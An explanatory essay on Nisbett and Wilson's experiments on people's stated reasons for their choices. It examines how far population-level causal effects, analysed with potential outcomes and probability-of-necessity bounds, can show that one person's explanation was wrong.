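# Population-level causal effects and the accuracy of an individual's self-report

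## What did Nisbett and Wilson test, and what did they conclude?

A causal self-report is a person's own account of what led to a choice, a judgement or an action. Social scientists have long asked people why they preferred a detergent, went to graduate school, moved house or divorced. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the University of Michigan psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that the answers are a poor guide to the real causes. Their evidence came mostly from experiments on groups. In a typical case, something the experimenters controlled shifted people's responses on average, but hardly anyone named it as a reason.

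Newell and Shanks, who are among the critics of Nisbett and Wilson's paper, credit it in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) with much of the willingness of today's experimental psychologists to believe in unconscious influences on behaviour. Researchers still dispute how far group averages can discredit one person's explanation on one occasion. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), for instance, argues that sceptics about introspection (the observation of one's own mental processes) have misread the paper's best-known study, in which shoppers chose among stockings. The same problem now arises with language models, which produce reasons for their answers whenever a user asks for them.

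### How such an experiment works

Manipulating a factor means setting it deliberately instead of waiting for it to vary by itself. To find out whether an advertisement sells soap, an experimenter shows it to some people and not to others. If a coin toss decides who sees it, the assignment is random, and with enough people the two groups will be much alike in age, income, taste in soap and everything else. If sales then differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the advertisement must have caused the difference.

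In a between-subjects experiment, each person encounters only one version of the factor. The result is an average effect, which is the difference in mean outcome between people who received the manipulation and people who did not. If 20% of viewers and 10% of non-viewers buy the soap, the average effect is ten percentage points.

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments add one more step, in which the experimenter asks each person about the response. The stated reason is what the person says when asked why. The wording of the question can greatly affect the answer. An open question ("Why did you choose that one?") leaves people to come up with a cause themselves, while a direct question names a factor and asks whether it made a difference. A factor that never came to mind may sound plausible once the experimenter mentions it, so the same person can leave it out of the open answer and agree to it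 a minute later.

### Four of the studies

Several cognitive psychologists had already suggested that people are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the process. Nisbett and Wilson noted that these writers were drawing on research on perception and memory and had no data on judgement or choice. They reviewed other experimenters' findings and ran a series of small studies to fill the gaps. They wanted everyday tasks, little deception, and topics that didn't much involve people's pride. They also took care that participants knew of both the critical factor and their own response, so that failing to connect the two could not be due to missing one of them.

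Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they did not choose the situations neutrally. They looked for factors that would affect people without their noticing, and for factors that would have no effect but seem important. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, many they expected to have no effect did have one, and by their own account they predicted the effects no better than the participants reported them. They do not say how they assigned people to conditions in the four studies below, though random assignment is the usual practice.

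In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Some pairs were meant to make a particular word more likely in a later task. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The experimenters tested eight such cues by comparing students who had learned a cue with students who had not. All eight raised the frequency of their target words, on average from 10% to 20%.

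Right after the task, the experimenters asked the students an open-ended question about why they had given each answer. Nearly all of the students could recall nearly all of the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. Instead they talked about the product, with reasons such as "Tide is the best-known detergent", "my mother uses it" or "I like the box". When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson did not take this as real awareness. For each word, they compared the number of students who reported an influence with the estimated number influenced, which they called the awareness ratio, and the two numbers matched poorly across words.

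Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study came about by accident when they were trying, without success, to influence shoppers through the smell of garments. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked passers-by in a shop which of several articles was of the best quality. In one version, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers favoured the right-most article in both versions, and with the stockings they preferred it to the left-most by almost four to one.

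A companion report, Wilson and Nisbett's *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior* (1978), has the full distribution. As relayed in Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani's *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers chose the four pairs, from left to right. With 52 people, that is 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, compared with about 13 expected for each pair if position made no difference. The position effect is measured against these equal shares, not against a second group of shoppers who judged the stockings without a left and a right, so it is not quite an average effect in the sense defined above.

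When the interviewer asked shoppers why they had chosen as they did, none mentioned position. Asked directly whether position had played a part, virtually all of them said no, many with a worried look that suggested they had misheard or thought the interviewer was mad. The 1977 paper does not list the reasons the shoppers gave, but later retellings do. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, says they cited softness or colour.

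The reason position mattered is unclear. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people habitually shop around, holding off from the first things they see. Newell and Shanks report that, according to the 1978 paper, the shoppers did look at the pairs one at a time from left to right. The effect does not occur with every display. Nakajima and colleagues found a preference for the right in a Japanese cafeteria and in Japanese supermarkets, but also cite several studies, one in Californian supermarkets, in which people favoured the middle. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found the right-hand preference only under a specific spatial arrangement.

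**A passage from a novel.** In the next two studies, participants made the opposite error by reporting that a factor had influenced them when it had no measurable effect. The experimenters had 152 psychology students read a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. One group read the text as published. A second group read it without a passage on the mess in the baby's crib, a third without a physical description of the baby, and a fourth without either. All the students rated the selection's emotional impact on a 7-point scale. The mean rating with each passage differed from the mean without it by less than 0.10.

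The paper reports no open-ended question in this experiment. The experimenters showed the students the passages and asked how each had affected the impact of the text. Of those who had read about the crib, 86% said that the passage had increased the impact. Two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said that it had made a difference, and of these, two and a half times as many reported an increase as a decrease. Students whose version lacked the passages guessed what effect they would have had, and their guesses followed almost exactly the same pattern.

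Ninety students watched a short documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. Some watched while a power saw ran in the hall, others watched with the projector out of focus, and a control group watched undisturbed. Everyone then rated how interesting the film was, how much it would affect other people, and how sympathetic they found the main character. Neither disturbance had a detectable effect on the ratings, which were if anything very slightly higher with a disturbance.

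The experimenter then apologised for the conditions and asked the students to mark, beside each rating, whether the noise or the poor focus had influenced it. So again people answered only a direct question, and the apology suggested that the conditions had done some harm. Of the students who had heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those with the blurred picture said the same of the poor focus, and Nisbett and Wilson called this their one demonstration of reasonably good accuracy.

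Most of the remaining studies had similar results. In one, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold and rigid. The warm version led most students to find his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, and the cold version led most to find them irritating. Students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who had seen the cold version claimed the reverse, that these features had made them like him less.

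### Three conclusions and a theory

Nisbett and Wilson's first conclusion was that people often cannot report correctly how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or choice. Sometimes people do not know that the stimulus was there, that they responded to it, or that any mental process took place. Nisbett and Wilson left open whether people have some introspective access to their thinking, but held that any such access is too weak to make these reports generally reliable.

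Nisbett and Wilson's second conclusion is that people asked about a cause may not consult any memory of how they reached their response. They may instead use beliefs they already held to judge whether that sort of stimulus would plausibly produce that sort of response. In that case, they report a stimulus that seems like a plausible cause and leave out one that doesn't. The third conclusion, which Nisbett and Wilson state without hedging, is that even correct reports come from causal beliefs that happen to fit the case, not from direct awareness.

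Nisbett and Wilson supported their conclusion with a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Most people could not think of the hardest solution, swinging one cord like a pendulum, until Maier set a cord swinging by brushing against it as if by accident. They then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Nisbett and Wilson reasoned that if a decoy could so easily replace the real cause in people's explanations, even those who named the real cause may only have picked a likely candidate.

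Some causal beliefs are explicit rules of a culture, such as that a driver stops because the light has changed. Others are part of its common sense, such as the idea that an athlete endorses an aftershave for the money. Still others come from personal observation, as when a golfer notices being grouchy after bad rounds. When people have no such belief to draw on, they may go by a resemblance in meaning between the stimulus and the response. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a guest who enjoyed a party and says, "I liked the people." On their account, the guest has asked why people in general enjoy parties, and has then checked memory only to make sure that no sworn enemies were there.

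Nisbett and Wilson thought a report goes wrong because a belief about causes is "incorrectly applied in the particular instance", not because such beliefs are mostly false. People should therefore report accurately when the real cause is easy to call to mind, looks plausible, and has few plausible rivals. For example, someone can say accurately why he dislikes a stranger who has just punched him.

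If participants answer from beliefs that they share with everyone around them, an outsider should be able to give the same answers without having taken part. Nisbett and Wilson therefore used an observer comparison, which tests whether people explain their own responses better than outsiders who have only a description. They drew partly on experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which people were less likely to help someone in distress the more bystanders there were. The participants insisted that the others had made no difference, and people who only heard the experiments described also predicted no effect. Outsiders also judged how strongly each cue in the word-pair study would affect its target word. Their judgements correlated positively with the participants' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a separate experiment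 on the same comparison.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness. Under this test, a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the stimulus and the response. They acknowledged that people know a great deal about themselves that outsiders do not, including their personal history, their sensations, what they are attending to and what they intend. Such knowledge can make someone's explanation better than an observer's. Nisbett and Wilson counted it as knowledge of the contents of the mind, and denied that it lets people observe the process that turns a stimulus into a response.

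### What the authors conceded

Nisbett and Wilson listed several weaknesses themselves. Shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. In the studies of the novel and the film, participants may have sensed what the experimenter expected to hear and said it. The studies also did not show how well people could do in better conditions, for instance if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a judgement, warned them to watch their own thinking, or coached them in doing so. Nisbett and Wilson claimed to have tested only the ordinary case, in which the question comes seconds or minutes after the response.

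The factors that worked raised the frequency of a response to between two and four times its comparison value, which is a large effect but leaves room for other causes. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that these factors may often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient for it, and that participants may therefore often have been right to say that something else mattered more. If a student needed both the word pair and a mother who used Tide to come up with the name, an answer that mentioned only the mother would still have been true.

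## Why does a shift in the average leave one person's stated reason untested?

Suppose a student who has learned the word pair "ocean–moon" names Tide and explains that his mother uses it. To find out whether the word pair influenced him, we would need to know what he would have said without it. Statisticians call his two possible responses, with and without the word pair, his potential outcomes, and the difference between them the individual effect. The pair made a difference if he would otherwise have named another brand, but not if he would have named Tide anyway.

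Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person on the same occasion. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth grader takes a test after a year on a new arithmetic programme, and nobody can know what the child would have scored after a year on the old one. Likewise, the student learned the word pair, so nobody can observe the answer he would have given without it.

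### When one case can stand in for another

Holland emphasizes the word "observe". People can still know something about an outcome they have not observed if they are willing to make an assumption. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is sure that the switch did it because she assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. She would have less reason to be sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

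The light switch example compares the same room before and after. Holland says this comparison requires two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response without the treatment does not depend on when it is measured. Causal transience means that going through the untreated condition, including being measured, does not change the later response to the treatment. A light bulb satisfies both well enough. But suppose a student names a detergent, learns the word pair, and then has to name a detergent again. He remembers his first answer, so he may repeat it to be consistent, change it because repeating it seems silly, or start to wonder why the psychologist is asking about detergent. His second answer is therefore a poor guide to what he would have said if he had learned the pair first.

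The other option is to use a second person. This requires unit homogeneity, the assumption that both people would respond identically with the treatment and identically without it. Laboratory scientists prepare their samples carefully to make this assumption plausible, though Holland points out that looking alike doesn't prove it. The assumption doesn't hold in general for the detergent question. On average, only a fifth of the students who had learned a cue gave its target word, so students with the same cue did not all respond alike. An experimenter could look for two students with the same age, shopping habits and detergent at home, but would still be guessing that they matched in whatever brings a brand name to mind.

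### What the average leaves open

Group experiments avoid these assumptions by estimating only the average of the individual effects. This average equals the mean response with the cue minus the mean response without it. The two means can come from different people, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. Holland calls this the statistical solution. He also warns that when effects vary a lot between people and we are interested in one particular person, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

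The average would apply to each person if the cue had the same effect on everyone, which Holland calls the assumption of constant effect. That assumption can't hold for a yes-or-no response with an average effect of ten percentage points, at least if each person has a definite answer in each condition. If "Tide" is scored as 1 and any other detergent as 0, the cue's effect on a person is 1 (it produced the answer), 0 (it changed nothing) or −1 (it prevented the answer), so it can't be 0.10 for anyone.

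Many different mixtures of people can produce that 0.10. Here are two invented populations of 100 people each, sorted by what each person would say in the two conditions:

| What the person would say | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| "Tide" with or without the cue | 10 | 0 |
| "Tide" only with the cue | 10 | 20 |
| "Tide" only without the cue | 0 | 10 |
| Another detergent in both conditions | 80 | 70 |
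| Total saying "Tide" if everyone gets the cue | 20 | 20 |
| Total saying "Tide" if nobody gets the cue | 10 | 10 |

In both populations, 20% say "Tide" with the cue and 10% say it without. But in population A, only 10 of the 20 people who say "Tide" with the cue needed it, while in population B all 20 needed it. An experimenter who gives the cue to one random group and withholds it from another learns only the last two rows, so they can't tell A from B, even with a very large experiment.

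The ten people in population B whom the cue puts off could exist, since someone who notices that "ocean" and "moon" lead to "Tide" might avoid the word because it is too obvious. Even if the experimenter could rule such people out and knew that the population was like A, the totals would not show which ten of the twenty had needed the cue, so a student who says "I'd have said Tide anyway" could belong to either group of ten.

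This uncertainty also affects the awareness ratio (reported influences divided by estimated ones). Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students a cue had influenced by subtracting the uncued target answers from the cued ones, which would give 10 for either population. If all 20 cued students who said "Tide" in population B correctly reported that the cue had influenced them, the ratio would be 200%. Nisbett and Wilson found ratios from 0 to 244% for their eight words, and took the high ones to mean that many more people had reported an influence than had probably been influenced. That interpretation is reasonable if the students resembled population A, but if they resembled population B, some of the apparent over-reporting was accurate.

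The table also assumes that each person's answer was settled in advance. If chance plays a part in which word comes to mind, each of the 100 people might instead have a 10% chance of saying "Tide" without the cue and a 20% chance with it, which would on average produce the same group totals. The cue would then have doubled everyone's chance of saying "Tide", but there might be no fact about what a particular student would have said without it.

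An average effect of zero is no more informative about individuals than a shift in the average. Holland recounts a 1935 dispute between the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman over what a field trial of crop treatments should test. Fisher's hypothesis was that the treatment made no difference to any plot of land. Neyman's was that it made no difference on average, and he thought that as long as the averages were equal, effects on single plots were "uninteresting and academic". That is sensible for a farmer choosing a fertiliser, but whether a reader was right to say that a passage in a novel had moved her is a question about one individual, like the effect on a single plot.

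### Claims about a kind of event and claims about one event

Philosophers have long debated this gap between general and singular causal claims. In an example from Glennan's *Singular and General Causal Relations* (2009), the claim that heating butter causes it to melt is general, while the claim that the heat applied to some particular butter yesterday evening caused it to melt is singular. The stocking study supports the general claim that position affects shoppers' choices, but judging one shopper's explanation requires the singular claim that position affected that shopper's choice.

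The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes three views of how general and singular causal claims are related. On one view, general claims merely sum up singular ones, so "drowsy driving causes crashes" means that particular episodes of drowsy driving generally cause particular crashes. On another, a singular claim is true at least partly because a general one is. Ellery Eells defended a third view, on which neither kind is more basic and very little about one follows from the other.

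A causal claim about one person doesn't simply follow from a general one. Hitchcock (1995), in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, states the simplest rule for inferring one from the other: David's smoking caused his lung cancer if David smoked, David developed lung cancer, and smoking causes lung cancer. By the same rule, the cue caused a student's answer if he learned the cue, he said "Tide", and the cue makes people say "Tide". But in population A, ten people meet all three conditions and would have said "Tide" without the cue.

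A claim about a single case can be true even if it runs against the general trend. In a story that Hitchcock takes from the statistician I. J. Good, Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff with a 90% chance of killing Sherlock Holmes below. Watson, who can't see Holmes, gets there first and shoves the boulder in a random direction, which cuts the chance to 10%. The boulder kills Holmes anyway. Watson's push caused the death, even though pushes like it generally prevent deaths. Similarly, a shopper who always takes the first acceptable stockings she sees might choose the left-most pair because of where it lay, although position generally steered people to the right.

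Eells and others took cases like this to show that singular and general causation are different relations. Hitchcock disagrees, arguing that people always judge a cause against some alternative and that the puzzle arises because they leave the alternative unstated. Watson's push lowered the risk compared with letting Moriarty push, and raised it compared with nobody pushing. So we can truthfully say both that Watson's push caused Holmes's death and that Holmes died despite it. Holland makes the same point about experiments, where a treatment's effect is always relative to another treatment or to no treatment.

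Even if Hitchcock is right that both kinds of claim describe the same sort of relation, the group experiment measured that relation only for the group. Jakob (2006), in *Hitchcock's (2001) treatment of singular and general causation*, reports that Hitchcock later argued that the usual contrast mixes up two distinctions: one between what actually caused something and what merely tends to cause it, and another between wide and narrow causation. Jakob regards these extra distinctions as unnecessary. The first is useful here, though, because a shopper could have a lasting tendency to pick things on the right that played no part in her choice of stockings.

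Even seeing both potential outcomes would not always show whether a person's stated reason is right, because something can cause an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a terminally ill patient dies of an accidental overdose of morphine. The disease would have killed her without the morphine, but almost all philosophers agree that the morphine caused her death. Likewise, one of the ten people in population A who would have said "Tide" regardless may have said it this time because of "ocean–moon", before any thought of his mother's laundry could produce the same word. The cue's individual effect on his answer would then be zero, but "because my mother uses it" would still be the wrong explanation.

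### From the group result to a false reason

Nisbett and Wilson moved quickly from groups to individuals. They argued that, whatever went on in the participants' heads, the experiments showed that the manipulated stimuli had produced the difference between the groups, yet participants did not mention these stimuli when explaining themselves. To conclude that a particular participant gave a false reason, one has to establish that the factor affected him, that he left out or denied its effect, and that the reason he gave was therefore false.

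A factor that shifts the average may make no difference to a particular person, as the two populations show for the word pairs. With the stockings, about six shoppers chose the left-most pair. Shoppers' general tendency to choose pairs on the right does not show that those six were wrong to deny that position influenced them, although some of them may have had a bias of their own.

The experimenter may also have picked the wrong factor. Newell and Shanks point out that the shoppers may have gone through the stockings from left to right with a rule such as "if the next pair is as good as the last one, take the next". In that case, position affected their choice only by fixing the order in which they looked at the pairs. A shopper who followed this rule from right to left would have ended up with the left-most pair. She would be right to deny that she favours the right-hand side, but wrong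 to deny that the arrangement of the table affected her choice. None of the shoppers is on record as mentioning such a rule, so this possibility makes their denials more understandable but doesn't show that they knew how they were choosing.

Someone who says "I liked the knit" has not denied that position had an effect, just as someone who says "the match lit because I struck it" has not denied that oxygen had one. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that if people do not know that an influential stimulus was present, whatever they say about the cause of their response will be "at least partially in error". That is too strong for an open-ended question, since an incomplete answer can be true in every part. The omission is an error only if the person meant the answer to be complete, or the listener had good reason to assume it was.

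People may also be answering a different question from the experimenter's. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry discusses the proposal that every causal claim contains an implicit "rather than". Adam's hunger caused him to eat the apple rather than toss it aside, but it did not cause him to eat the apple rather than the pear. Similarly, a shopper who hears "Why did you choose that pair?" may explain why she thought it was a good pair rather than a poor one, while the experimenter wants to know why she chose it rather than the identical pair beside it. The texture of the stocking could be a true answer to the question she heard without answering the experimenter's.

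Nisbett and Wilson give an example from an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, in which people took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some of them had first swallowed a dummy pill that they were led to believe would cause palpitations and trembling hands. These participants tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for symptoms caused by the shocks. Afterwards, the interviewer told each of them that he had taken more shock than average and asked why. A typical participant said that he used to build radios at 13 or 14 and had maybe got used to shocks.

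Compared with the average participant, he may have been right. Someone who grew up with radio parts could well tolerate more current than his classmates, with or without a pill. But the experimenters were comparing how he did after taking the pill with how he would have done without it. The interviewer's question did not mention that comparison, and he had experienced the shocks only after taking the pill, so he probably had little reason to think of it.

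Hogarth (2014), in *Automatic processes, emotions, and the causal field*, a commentary on Newell and Shanks, raises the general version of this problem by asking whether the investigator's causal field is the relevant one. A causal field is the background that someone takes for granted when picking out a cause. The experimenter has seen both conditions, so the pill stands out as the thing that varied, but for a participant who experienced only one condition, the pill was part of the constant background.

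This defence works much better for open questions than for direct ones. When the interviewer asked the shoppers whether position could have affected their choice, they said no, which goes further than leaving position out of their reasons. If a shopper would have chosen differently with the stockings in another order, it is hard to find a comparison that makes her "no" true. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, asks how exactly the question was worded and what position was supposed to have affected. A shopper might have thought the interviewer was asking whether she counted being on the right as a point in a stocking's favour. That is possible, but it is somewhat generous to read all the denials this way.

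Suppose the cue influenced a student's answer and he sincerely denied it. His denial is wrong, but he also explained his answer by saying that his mother uses Tide, and the experimenters didn't vary which brand anyone's mother used. To test that explanation the way they tested the cue, they would have needed to compare him with a version of himself from a household that used another brand. His answer may have depended on both the cue and his mother's brand, so evidence that the cue influenced him doesn't show that his explanation was false.

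Some reasons would be hard to test by any experiment. Holland counts as causes only things that could, at least in principle, be treatments in an experiment. He contrasts three explanations of a good exam result. "Because her teacher coached her" fits easily, since the coaching could be withheld. "Because she is a woman" names an attribute that no experimenter could assign to her. "Because she studied" falls in between, since forcing her to study, or stopping her, changes what the explanation was about. "I like the box" has a similar problem, since giving people a different box is not quite the same as making them stop liking this one.

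The stockings seem to leave less room for doubt, because the four pairs were identical. The four nightgowns differed, so a woman who praised the fabric of her choice may have been right that it was better, but no pair of stockings had a better knit than the others. A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks concludes that any reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong, but rejects the wider lesson that people cannot introspect their reasons. On this view, judging introspection by choices made for no good reason is like judging colour vision in the dark, because introspection has nothing to find.

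*Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* goes further and says that, because the stockings were all the same, the shoppers would generally not have based their preference on any perceived reason. It gives "knit, sheerness, and weave" as the kind of reason they offered. In the 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson use that phrase to list features that would seem to people like plausible reasons for liking stockings, not to report what the shoppers said.

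Sandis thinks this line of argument confuses the consideration on which a person acts with whatever explains why she came to believe it or care about it. The position of the stockings may explain why a shopper mistakenly thought the right-most pair was smoother. If she then chose it because she thought it was smoother, she reports her reason correctly even though she is wrong about the stockings. Sandis finds the same pattern in a marketing test that Vance Packard described in the 1950s. Housewives tried what they believed were three different detergents, though only the boxes differed. They complained that the one in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the mostly blue box left clothes looking dirty, and they praised the third. The box shaped their opinion of the detergent, but according to Sandis, a woman who then picks the third box does so because she thinks it contains the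 better product.

The detergent test also weakens the argument that identical goods give people no perceived reason to prefer one of them, since the housewives reported differences where there were none. But Sandis's reading of the stocking study requires that the shopper already thought the pair smoother when she chose it. If she settled on the last pair she handled, and thought of its smoothness only when the interviewer asked why, then "I chose it because it was smoother" is false as an account of her reason too. The two versions differ in whether one shopper thought of the smoothness before she chose or a few seconds after, and both are compatible with 40% of shoppers choosing the pair on the right.

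## How many people can group data prove wrong?

Comparing two group totals can establish the minimum number of people whose explanations were wrong, but it cannot identify them. Suppose 10 in every 100 students say "Tide" without a word cue and 20 in every 100 say it with one. The cue must have changed the answers of at least 10 of every 100 students who learned it. If all 100 deny that it made a difference, at least 10 of them are wrong.

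### From two totals to a range

The two invented populations above had the same totals, but 10 people needed the cue in one and 20 in the other. A little algebra shows that these are the extremes. Let p1 be the share of people who give the response with the factor, and p0 the share who give it without. Let b be the share who respond only with the factor, and c the share who respond only without it. Everyone else does the same thing either way, so

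p1 − p0 = b − c.

Since c can't be negative, b is at least p1 − p0. b can't be larger than p1, because everyone counted in b responds when the factor is present. It also can't be larger than 1 − p0, because none of them respond when the factor is absent.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls the people in b Responders. Their share of the whole population is the probability of necessity and sufficiency. To judge explanations, though, we want to know about the people who actually gave the response. The probability of necessity is the share, among people who met the factor and gave the response, who would not have given it without the factor. In a randomised experiment it equals b divided by p1, so it must lie between

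max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) and min(1, (1 − p0)/p1).

Judea Pearl derived these limits in 1999 and, with Jin Tian, in 2000. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) explains that the limits are sharp, meaning that every value between them is the true value in some possible population that would produce exactly the same totals. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of p1 and p0 but doesn't close the gap between the limits.

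With rates of 20% and 10%, the lower limit is 0.5. The upper formula gives 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the upper limit is 1. Between half and all of the students who learned the cue and said "Tide" needed the cue to say it. Getting a single number requires assuming monotonicity, meaning that the factor never affects anyone in the direction opposite to its average effect. Then c is zero, b is 10%, and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.5.

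The upper limit falls below 1 only when p1 and p0 add up to more than 100%. If 80% of people did something with a factor and 60% did it without, the probability of necessity would be between 0.25 and 0.5. At least half of the people who did it with the factor would be right to say they'd have done it anyway. Group data can therefore support people who deny an influence, but only when the response is common, and naming one particular detergent is not a common response.

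Other data can narrow the range. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives tighter limits on b for researchers who also know how people respond when nobody assigns the factor. Prior information about the participants can help even more. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical treatment that raises a response from 10% to 40% in one half of the population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. Overall, the response falls from 45% to 25%. The totals alone therefore give a lower limit of zero, but analysing the halves separately shows that at least 60% of the treated people who responded needed the treatment to do so. The example also shows how monotonicity can fail in a sound randomised experiment.

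### Reading the awareness ratio

The denominator of Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratio is the number of target answers with the cue minus the number without it. If the two groups are equally large, this difference reflects b − c. It equals b only under monotonicity, meaning that the cue put no one off the target word. If the cue did put anyone off, the denominator is too small and the ratio is too high.

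The error makes the students look more aware than they were, so low ratios are better evidence than high ones. A ratio of 0 for a word means that no student reported an influence, although the cue changed at least the number of answers given in the denominator. Sampling error aside, every student whose answer the cue changed failed to report a real influence, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about monotonicity.

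The highest ratio, 244%, could in principle come from accurate reports, as in population B. If 20 of 100 cued students gave the target word and all 20 correctly reported an influence, the denominator would be about 8, so the cue must also have stopped about 12 students from saying the word. A word pair in a memory test is unlikely to do that, so Nisbett and Wilson were probably right that some students reported an influence that wasn't there, though the totals alone don't prove it.

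A ratio of 100% would not have shown that the students were accurate, either, because the two numbers could count different people. If 10 of 20 students needed the cue to say "Tide" and 10 reported an influence, the 10 who reported it could be the 10 who would have said "Tide" anyway.

If the smallest possible number of influenced people plus the number who denied an influence exceeds the total number of people, the excess is the minimum number of wrong denials, because at least that many people must be in both groups. Across the eight words, the average rate of target answers was 20% with a cue and 10% without, so at least half of the cued target answers depended on the cue (assuming about equally many students learned each one). Almost nobody mentioned a cue when asked an open question, so at least nearly half of the explanations left out something that had made a difference.

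When asked directly, about a third of the students said that the words had probably had an effect. If the same was true of those who gave target answers, two thirds of them denied it or were unsure. Since at least half of them were influenced, the totals prove only about one in six of them wrong (1/2 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/6). The real figure could be as high as a half under monotonicity, and as high as two thirds without it. If only half of the students had denied an influence, the totals would not have proved any denial wrong.

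### The stockings

For the stockings, the baseline p0 is assumed rather than measured. It is an equal split, with 13 shoppers choosing each pair. In Wilson and Nisbett's 1978 figures, about 8 more shoppers than that chose the right-most pair and 3 more chose the pair next to it, so at least 11 people must have chosen a different pair than they would have under the baseline.

For the right-most pair alone, the lower limit on the probability of necessity is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.40, or about 0.38, and the upper limit is 1. If all 52 shoppers denied that position had played a part, the totals prove that at least 11 of them were wrong, and all 52 could have been. The distribution of choices therefore proves only about a fifth of the shoppers wrong, though the study is famous for showing that practically everybody was mistaken about the choice.

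Even that fifth is uncertain, because if each of 52 shoppers had picked a pair at random, the more popular pairs would still have had a combined surplus of about 5 people on average. Chance would produce an imbalance as large as the study's between 1% and 2% of the time, so position probably had an effect, but the true minimum could be well below 11.

The lower limit also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The "almost four to one" ratio in the 1977 paper compares the right-most pair with the left-most. Using the left-most pair's 12% as p0 would raise the lower limit from 0.38 to 0.70. But position may be why so few people chose the left-most pair, so 12% can't be taken as an estimate of what shoppers would do if position didn't matter.

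An equal split would not have shown that position had no influence either, because it would also result if a quarter of the shoppers always chose the left-most pair, a quarter the next one, and so on. An experiment described by Nakajima and colleagues suggests that people can have opposite biases. Participants in a mock shop wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm to steer them towards using a particular hand, and took six items from shelves that each held four identical objects. They took 62% of the items from the right-most row when they used the right hand, but 63% from the left-most row and 7% from the right-most when they used the left.

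This experiment has the comparison group that the stocking study lacked. If the researchers assigned the cuff at random, at least 89% of the right-most picks made with the right hand would have gone elsewhere with the left hand, since (0.62 − 0.07)/0.62 is 0.89. If the participants had all denied that the hand mattered, most of those denials would have been provably wrong, at least for these picks. The same researchers' survey of Japanese supermarkets could prove very few people wrong, even though the overall preference for the right was statistically reliable. Where a product filled four rows, shoppers had taken 181 of 616 items from the right-most row, and moving just 38 choices would have made the rows equal.

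### When the average doesn't move

When a factor has no average effect, the reports in doubt are instead those that claim an influence. Of the students who read the Updike selection with the crib passage, 86% said the passage had increased the emotional impact. If they were all correct, and the passage raised the impact by the same amount for each of them, the other 14% must have felt an average drop about six times as large (86/14 ≈ 6.1) to leave the mean unchanged.

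If the mean truly did not change, the 86% can't all have been moved up by a full point on the 7-point scale. The other 14% would have had to drop by slightly more than six points, and the ends of the scale are only six points apart. An increase of half a point would require a drop of about three points, which would mean that one reader in seven found the drowning of a baby far less moving because of some sentences about a messy crib. The data don't contradict any single student's report, but it is very hard to believe nearly all of them at once.

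The argument is weaker against small increases. The means differed by less than 0.10, so 86% of the readers could have felt an increase of 0.11 points without anyone feeling a drop. The question was only whether the passage had increased the impact. A student who felt such a slight increase could truthfully say yes and still circle the same number.

Sampling error adds even more uncertainty. If the four groups were equal in size, about 76 students read the passage and 76 did not. The paper gives no measure of how widely the ratings varied, but if the standard deviation was 1.5 points, the true average effect could easily be almost half a point above or below the observed one. In that case, nearly all the readers could have been right about a modest increase. The study makes a large and widespread effect implausible, but it provides little other evidence against the 86%.

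The students' reports about the other passage, which described the baby, are easier to reconcile with the result. About 48% said that it had increased the impact, 19% that it had decreased it, and a third that it had made no difference. The mean would not change if the average decrease were two and a half times the average increase. The description might well have reduced the impact by two or three points for a reader who found it sentimental, while increasing it by one point for others.

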